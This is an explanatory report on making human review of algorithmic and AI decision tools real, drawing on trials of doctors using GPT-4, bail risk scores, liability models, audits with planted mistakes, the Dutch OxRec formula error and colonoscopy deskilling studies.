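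In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own answer. Their randomised trial involved 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 85 percent on written cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75 percent that doctors scored with ordinary resources such as medical websites. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

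The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. When doctors answered first, they pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The program had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but in a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the diagnoses that doctors typically gave on their own in only 3 percent of cases. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the AI on the case file alone and reveal the result after the doctor has answered. Newer models may be less easily influenced, but a separate run costs almost nothing.

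Recording a first view doesn't stop people from changing it for bad reasons. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts moved on average about halfway from their own baseline assessment towards the AI's, and further under time pressure.

Staff who follow the tool's mistakes should therefore make their own judgment before seeing its output. If they instead ignore a tool that is better than they are, seeing its output first may help.

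When people defer to an algorithm because they fear blame, recording their own judgment before they see its output at least makes the deference visible. The school therapist might write that a student can safely go home, then see a high score and keep the student in care. The file would show her supervisor how the score changed her decision. Judging first might also protect her if she kept to her view, since mock jurors blamed a radiologist less when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag.

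### Show how uncertain the score is

Lee and colleagues measured how much an arbitrary difference in a score affects a real decision. They built two models to predict which applicants a selective American university would admit, using the same method but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores out of 10 differed for 73 percent of applicants. In the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications.

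Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. That could easily be chance. But the data can't quite rule out an effect of one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, since only about 4 percent of these applicants got in.

The officers saw no error rates or warning about uncertainty, so the experiment didn't test whether such information helps. It also can't show whether they ignored the score or sensibly treated small differences as noise. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, with no cut-off or recommendation, which may be why it had so little influence. A court could present its risk score in the same way.

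The sheet should also give the score as a frequency. A judge is less likely to misread "of every 100 people released with this score, about 45 were arrested" than "5 out of 6".

This won't guarantee good use of the score. The Danish doctors knew how accurate their AI was and still misjudged its results. Green cites research in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more. Showing a range to account for outcomes the court never sees also makes it easier for a judge to do what she already wanted. If the sheet shows 12 to 52 percent, she can cite the top to detain someone or the bottom to release him.

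### Ask for reasons whichever way the decision goes

If staff have to justify only their overrides, as in Poland's job centres, agreeing is easier than disagreeing. Requiring them to justify agreement as well removes that advantage. There is little evidence for either rule. Green lists written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate, and the Allegheny staff rejected many wrong scores despite such a rule.

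The main drawback is the time required, which was two hours a day for the caseworker with 60 clients. If she instead writes two-minute notes only on her six overrides and on six agreements that the software picks at random, the notes take 24 minutes. But every override still adds two minutes of writing, while an agreement adds about 13 seconds on average, so most of the pressure to agree remains.

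For bail, it probably makes more sense to base the requirement on what happens to the defendant. A judge would write full reasons for every detention, whether or not the tool had advised it, and a short note for every release. Agreeing with the tool would then save her no work. Detaining someone would take more effort than releasing them, which suits a court whose judges are too harsh. A hospital that sends too many sick patients home could ask doctors for fuller reasons when they discharge someone.

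"High risk score" shouldn't count as a reason, because the judge could write it without opening the file. She should have to name something she checked about this defendant.

### Review how people decided, and not just what happened next

Outcome accountability means judging people by their results, and process accountability means judging them by how they reached a decision. Suppose a judge releases a man with a 15 percent risk and he commits a crime. Reviewers who look only at the outcome would count her decision as a failure. If they reviewed her process instead, they would check whether she read the file, found out why he had missed court and considered supervision, and they would check the same things if he had stayed out of trouble.

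Psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly specific conditions. People need to know before they form a view that they will have to explain it. The person they answer to should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they decided. People also shouldn't know what that person thinks, or they will tend to say what that person wants to hear. So if a manager is known to dislike overrides, staff will agree with the algorithm more often without necessarily thinking more carefully.

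Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss a problem when the computer missed it, or to follow a wrong instruction.

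This is compatible with the idea that fear of blame makes people defer. The students could check the computer against more reliable information, so checking was the best way to avoid trouble. A bail judge can't look up whether a defendant will offend, so if she has to answer only for releases that go wrong, the best way to avoid trouble is to follow advice to detain.

A newer experiment supports judging people by results. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process, and so did those held accountable for both. But forecasters can learn whether they were right whichever way they predicted, whereas judges find out only about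 the people they release.

A court should review a single bail decision by how the judge made it, and consider outcomes only across many decisions. If a judge releases 200 people with an average risk of 15 percent, about 30 can be expected to offend. If 32 do, that doesn't suggest she was careless, even if one of those cases was on the news. If 55 do, the court should find out why. The court also has to review a sample of her decisions to detain.

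McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people who evaluate a judge's reasoning may already know how the case ended, which can bias their evaluation. The court should therefore pick cases at random and hide the outcome from the reviewer. Judges who write well still have an advantage in these reviews, and a judge who learns the right phrases could pass without having thought about the defendant.

### Don't make agreement the cheaper mistake

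Removing a person's liability to ease her fear of blame can also remove her reason to check the AI's work. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic that decides what share of the cost of a mistake its doctors bear. A doctor can confirm the AI's diagnosis in five minutes and be right 90 percent of the time, or spend ten minutes on her own diagnosis and be right 95 percent of the time.

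In the model, a mistake costs 2,000, and the doctor values the extra effort of working independently at 60. Working independently prevents 5 mistakes in 100 cases, which saves an average of 100 per case. If she bears half the liability, she gets only 50 of that saving, less than the 60 at which she values her effort, so she confirms the AI's diagnosis. She works independently only if her share is above 60 percent. The clinic minimises its own costs by setting the doctors' share at 40 percent, so all its doctors confirm the AI's diagnoses.

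Xiao chose these numbers rather than measuring them. Xiao also assumes that doctors who judge carefully are more accurate than doctors who quickly confirm the AI's answer, whereas in Everett and colleagues' trial the AI alone scored well above doctors working without it. Still, the model shows that a hospital can't stop doctors from deferring too much to AI just by promising to pay for everything.

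A doctor's deference to an AI depends on whether she bears more of the loss from a mistake she made alone than from one she shared with the tool. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 2,000, and she bears 30 percent of it if she followed the AI and 90 percent if she overrode it. She thinks that following the AI has a 12 percent chance of being wrong and overriding it has a 6 percent chance. She therefore expects to lose 72 by following it (0.12 × 0.30 × 2,000) and 108 by overriding it (0.06 × 0.90 × 2,000). She follows it, although she thinks this is twice as likely to harm the patient. If her share were the same in both cases, she would override it.

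The rest of the liability should go to whoever could have prevented the mistake. The supplier should pay if it hid an error rate or sold a tool that didn't work as described. The hospital should pay if it gave the doctor 90 seconds per scan or picked a bad cut-off. Otherwise, as Green warns, both can praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the person using it when they don't. Hospitals and banks can settle some of this by contract. In American courts, people generally can't sue judges for damages over their rulings, so judges mainly face blame from voters, newspapers and superiors.

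An institution can also promise not to discipline or mark down anyone whose override turned out badly, as long as they recorded a relevant reason before they knew the outcome. The promise should apply on the same terms to people who agreed with the AI. A hospital can't stop a patient suing, but it can pay the damages itself and keep the result out of the doctor's appraisal. Unlike deleting the AI's output, this leaves the patient with the evidence. A chief judge could explain publicly, before any scandal, that some low-risk people will offend and that the court won't disown a judge who followed the procedure.

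Staff would have to believe the promise, and there seems to be no good test of whether it changes their decisions. In bail cases, the promise matters mainly for decisions to release someone.

### When protection shelters a bad override

A rule that protects honest mistakes can also protect lazy or prejudiced decisions, and prejudice may have influenced some of the Virginia judges' overrides. The experiment with US federal judges suggests that a prejudiced judge can easily write an acceptable reason.

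The institution can limit this by protecting single decisions but not patterns. Suppose a judge overrides advice to release for 20 of 100 Black defendants and 8 of 100 white defendants with the same scores. Even if each of her 28 notes looks reasonable on its own, she should have to explain the difference. The promise also shouldn't block a discrimination complaint, an appeal or compensation for the person harmed.

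Ordinary, well-meaning judges are a bigger worry. If nine in ten judges make worse decisions when they override, as Angelova and colleagues estimate, encouraging more overrides will do harm even if nobody is prejudiced. Protection should therefore depend on the type of reason a judge gives. A court could protect overrides based on an error in the record, an explanation for a missed court date or a documented threat, but not those based on a missing telephone number. This will sometimes expose a judge who notices something important that isn't on the list of protected reasons, so the court needs a way to add to it.

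### One bail case, from the file to the reasons

The 21-year-old shoplifting suspect scored 5 out of 6 for both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. Suppose his court uses a chart like the one in New Orleans, which would send him to a detention hearing, and a public body has already set the weights from the earlier example. A new arrest counts as 10 units of harm, detention as 4, and supervision as 1, but supervision also halves the risk of arrest.

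1. The judge reads the file without the score. She asks why he missed court last year, and he says the notice went to an address he had left. The clerk finds the returned letter.
2. She records a provisional decision to release him under supervision, and puts his risk of a new arrest without supervision at 40 percent.
3. The clerk shows her the scores as frequencies. On Tuolumne County's figures, about 31 of every 100 people with his score for missing court failed to appear, and about 45 of every 100 with his score for a new arrest were arrested. The sheet also lists where his points came from.
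4. She looks for facts that only she or only the tool has used. Last year's missed date gave him 2 of his 5 points for missing court, and she now has a good explanation for it. She has nothing comparable on new arrests, so she accepts 45 percent. She doesn't raise it further for his pending charge, because the score already includes that.
5. She compares the options. Release without conditions does 4.5 units of harm on average, detention does 4, and supervision does 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. She chooses supervision, and adds text reminders in case he loses track of another date.
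6. She fills in the same form she would use if she agreed with the chart. She writes that the returned letter explains last year's absence, that she accepts the tool's estimate for new arrests, and that supervision does less expected harm than jail at that level of risk. She adds that he still has about a 22 percent chance of arrest.

The judge has rejected the chart's advice but accepted the tool's prediction of a new arrest. If the defendant had admitted getting the notice and ignoring it, she would have had no reason to discount his score for missing court, but under these weights she still wouldn't have jailed him.

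If police arrest him next month, anyone who opens the file will find both the 5 out of 6 and a note from the day of the hearing that gives the risk and explains why she accepted it.

This might take six minutes per defendant, so a hearing officer with 45 defendants would need four and a half hours, compared with an hour and a half at two minutes each. If the court doesn't have that much time, it could keep the full procedure for people who might be detained. With ten such defendants and two minutes for each of the other 35, the sitting would take just over two hours.

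## Test whether human review is real, and withdraw the tool when it is not

Even if a court gives its judges more time, protects careful overrides and asks for reasons whichever way they decide, it may still not know whether they catch the tool's mistakes. Some organisations don't even know that they have no real review. Chambers reports that the ICO, a UK regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it.

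The override rate can't distinguish a good reviewer from a bad one. It's easy to count, and managers who want to check whether human review is real usually start with it.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a tool makes recommendations in 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and gets 100 of them wrong. Overriding a wrong recommendation then always fixes it, and overriding a right one always creates a new mistake, so

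mistakes left = tool's mistakes − right overrides + wrong overrides.

Three people review the same 1,000 cases:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Ben | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Anna and Ben both override the tool 5 percent of the time, but Anna removes 30 mistakes and Ben adds 40. Ben would have done just as well by overriding the tool on 50 random files, because one in ten of its recommendations is wrong and he was right in 5 of his 50 overrides. Clara may not have opened any files, but her decisions still contain fewer mistakes than Ben's.

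If a missed case and a false alarm do equal harm, a reviewer improves on the tool only when more than half of her overrides are right. She can be right less often if her overrides prevent the more harmful mistake. For example, if a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a needless scan, a radiologist who orders 19 needless scans to find one cancer has still helped.

An institution therefore needs to know how many of the tool's mistakes a reviewer catches (40 of 100 for Anna) and how many of its right answers she wrongly overrides (10 of 900). It can count these only in cases where it knows the right answer.

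### Planting mistakes

An institution can test reviewers with settled cases, where it already knows the right answer, by attaching a wrong recommendation to each and mixing them in with ordinary work. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. There seems to be no published trial of this method on judges or loan officers.

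A hospital could take 20 old scans with cancers that biopsies later confirmed, label them "clear" as if the AI had read them, and add them to a radiologist's list. Catching only 6 would be worrying, but 20 scans are too few to judge her by, since her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. The hospital should therefore pool results from its whole staff. It should also include some scans where the AI is right but looks wrong, because otherwise a radiologist who always disagrees with the AI would get a perfect score.

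Planted mistakes only show how staff handle the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant, and the people who design the test will probably choose fairly obvious ones. When the radiologist misses a planted mistake, the test also doesn't show whether they trusted the AI, were in a hurry, or were afraid to contradict it.

Courts should not use false scores to test judges in live cases. A false score at a real bail hearing would deceive both the judge and the defendant's lawyer, and it could put a man in jail, if only until someone corrected it. Courts can test judges on closed or invented files instead, although the judges will know that nobody's liberty is at stake.

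A bank has more freedom than a hospital to run these tests because it can invent the applicant. A hospital can add an old scan to a live list if the software keeps the resulting report out of every patient's record, but at five minutes a scan, 20 test scans take 100 minutes that could have gone to real patients. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when, and the hospital shouldn't punish anyone for a single miss, because that would give staff one more thing to fear.

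### Judging a sample without the tool

A blind sample measures how much the tool changes decisions. The court draws closed files at random, removes the scores, and asks judges who haven't seen the cases what they would have done.

Suppose 200 defendants had high scores, and judges detained 130 of them at their hearings. Later, one group of judges reads the same files without the scores and would detain 80. A similar group reads them with the scores and would detain 110. The two groups differ only in whether they saw the scores, so the scores account for the extra 30. The gap between 110 and 130 may come from fear of blame, since no one can be blamed for a decision about a closed file. But the judges at the hearings also met the defendants, which could explain the gap too.

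These numbers don't show which decisions were better. If the tool predicts more accurately than the judges do, 110 detentions could be better than 80.

A hospital can also switch its tool off on randomly chosen days and compare how patients do with and without it. This test is fair to patients only while nobody knows whether they do better with the tool.

### What ordinary records can add

Time records are an easy way to find review that can't be real. A reviewer who closes 240 files in an eight-hour shift spends two minutes on each, on average. If a file takes five minutes to read, she hasn't read most of them. Long times are much weaker evidence that she did read the files, because she may have left one open over lunch. It's more useful to check whether she slows down when the file contradicts the score.

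The institution should also measure overrides separately for the people a tool recommends and the people it rejects. The ICO describes a hiring manager who weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, then rejects another with a click because of a low score. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 applicants. The manager turns down 60 of those 200 and reinstates 4 of the other 800. The overall override rate is 6.4 percent, but it's 30 percent for the applicants the tool recommended and 0.5 percent for those it rejected. The applicants the tool rejected had almost no human review, and they are the ones who lose a job if the tool is wrong.

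Comparing overrides by race, sex or type of case can expose a prejudiced reviewer. It can also expose a fault in the tool, for example if staff keep raising one group's scores and lowering another's. Equal override rates don't prove fairness, because if a tool is too harsh on one group, good reviewers will override it more often for that group.

The timing of decisions also matters, as the bail judges facing re-election showed. If judges suddenly follow more recommendations to detain after a scandal or before an election, while defendants' scores stay the same, fear is a likely reason. This comparison misses judges who are always afraid. It also needs many judges, because a single judge could go from following 10 of 20 recommendations one month to 14 of 20 the next by chance.

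### Scoring overrides when outcomes are missing

Real overrides are hard to score because the court sees outcomes only for the people it releases, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a judge overrides the tool 50 times in a year. She releases 30 people the tool would have detained, and 24 of them stay out of trouble. She detains 20 people the tool would have released, and nobody can find out what they would have done. Between 24 and 44 of her overrides were right, or 48 to 88 percent, so she could have done slightly worse than the tool in these cases or much better.

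The court can still compare her 30 releases with those of other judges who overrode the tool for similar defendants. If cases reach judges more or less by chance, it can also use the method from the bail study and compare her decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rate. It can check her reasons without waiting for outcomes. For example, if she wrote that a court notice went to an old address, a clerk can look for the returned letter.

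People can find other faults without outcome data. If a tool's formula is public, anyone with access to the software can enter a few test cases and check whether it gives the right scores.

### The Dutch tool with its formulas swapped

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. Their tool, OxRec, used 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug misuse, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years, and labelled the risk low, medium or high. On paper, the tool was subordinate to the officers' judgment, because they made their own structured assessment, compared it with the tool's, and could depart from the tool if they gave reasons.

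In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2025), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that the software had been wrong since it was introduced in 2018. Someone had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for everyone else, so it rated prisoners too low and other people too high. The weight for drug problems was also wrong, at 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectors found these faults by comparing the program code with the published model.

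They then used computer simulations to estimate the combined effect of these faults and of flaws in how the service had adapted the model. The tool gave the wrong label for general reoffending in about 21 percent of cases, a little below the quarter that the Future of Privacy Forum reported. The label was too low in about 14 percent of cases and too high in about 7 percent. For violent reoffending, about 6 percent of labels were wrong.

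In 2023 and 2024, OxRec was used about 43,500 times a year, and officers' own judgment differed from its result in 22 percent of cases. They disagreed far more often than the Polish counsellors or the Spanish police did, but that rate alone doesn't show that the review worked. If the disagreements had nothing to do with the faults, they would have fallen on only about 2,000 of the roughly 9,000 wrong labels each year. Nobody knows how many wrong labels the officers caught.

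The service had made them hard to catch. Officers couldn't see how much each fact counted towards the score. A training podcast told them their own judgment was about as reliable as a coin toss, and the training encouraged them in some situations to use the tool's result instead of their own. In interviews with five officers, the inspectors heard that OxRec counted as much as the officer's own estimate and could settle doubtful cases, although some officers said they could certainly depart from it.

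Better training probably wouldn't have been enough, because the typical error was about five or six percentage points. An officer can't tell from talking to a man that his risk is 39 percent and not 34. People who review one case at a time may notice an absurd score, but they will usually miss a small error that affects everyone. A technician with the published formula and a dozen test cases could have found the swap in an afternoon.

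The service also had a chance to examine the tool more closely in 2020, when the professor Gijs van Dijck warned that its neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service decided there was no discrimination and did not try to measure it. The swapped formulas were a separate problem, but a proper audit might have found them five years earlier.

The inspectorate told the service's leaders about its first findings in July 2025. They had the swap fixed that autumn but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026, nearly eight years after its introduction. The state secretary explained in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that a responsible pause had taken time to prepare. During the pause, officers would continue their structured assessments, with checks such as having a colleague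 review the advice. The plan was to bring OxRec back once the service had made all the improvements.

The state secretary also wrote that nobody can establish whether the faults changed the officers' advice, because a human judgment can't be reconstructed afterwards. If officers had recorded their own view before seeing the score, the service could at least have counted how often they moved towards a wrong label.

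### Whether staff can still work without the tool

An institution can withdraw a tool safely only if its staff can still do the job without it. The best-known evidence that staff may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).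 Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused without it. But their study was observational and had no group of doctors who never got the AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up capacity, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

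The explanation is less certain because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients on days with the AI, compared with 28.4 percent before they had it. Perhaps the AI made up for only half of the skill they had lost, or perhaps something else lowered the rate on all days. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez calls the finding an early signal, which seems about right.

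A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had the AI. Afterwards they were at 36.3 percent, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, that was no real change from where they had started. (The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps did few of the later examinations, which pushed up the group's rate.)

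This isn't quite a replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes small growths, which doctors may be most likely to miss. With only six experienced doctors, the estimate is imprecise enough to be consistent with either a fall to about 23 percent or a rise to about 31 percent. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have improved with practice during that time.

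While this debate continues, a hospital can measure its doctors' detection rate before it buys an AI, then switch the AI off on some days and keep measuring. If the rate on those days stays below the earlier rate, the hospital should schedule more practice without the AI. Trainees who have always worked with the AI need a separate test, because they have no earlier rate for comparison.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

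The Dutch inspectorate thought it logical to pause OxRec if the service couldn't fix it quickly, but it also noted the service's view that a pause would seriously disrupt its work. Most organisations will be in this position once they depend on a tool, so before they start using it, they should decide what would make them stop.

The ICO expects organisations to set a target accuracy and an acceptable error rate, and to log overrides with the reasons for them. It also suggests having a manual fallback, and agreeing how long it should run while developers fix the system. A probation service could adopt rules like these, with its own numbers:

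- Stop the same day if the software gives a different score from the published formula on any test case. Repeat the check after every update.
- If staff catch fewer than half of the planted mistakes, cut their caseload and test again within three months. If they fail again, withdraw the recommendation.
- Withdraw the tool if staff make more mistakes with it than without it in a blind sample with known answers.
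- Suspend it for any group whose scores staff keep correcting in the same direction, until someone has found out why.

Someone who didn't choose the tool should have the power to apply these rules. The service should keep enough records to find the people a faulty score affected. A lender, for instance, could rescore everyone it had refused and invite those who now pass to apply again.

Without such rules, a tool may stay in use long after people know it works badly, or be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Poland, auditors found the profiling of unemployed people ineffective, but the scheme ended only after a court ruling about who could choose the data. If parliament had approved the same data, that would have resolved the court's objection without improving the scores.

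Flint made the opposite mistake when it gave up an accurate pipe-finding tool under pressure from residents. If the city had first let the tool and its human replacements each choose where to dig on a few streets, it would have known which to keep.
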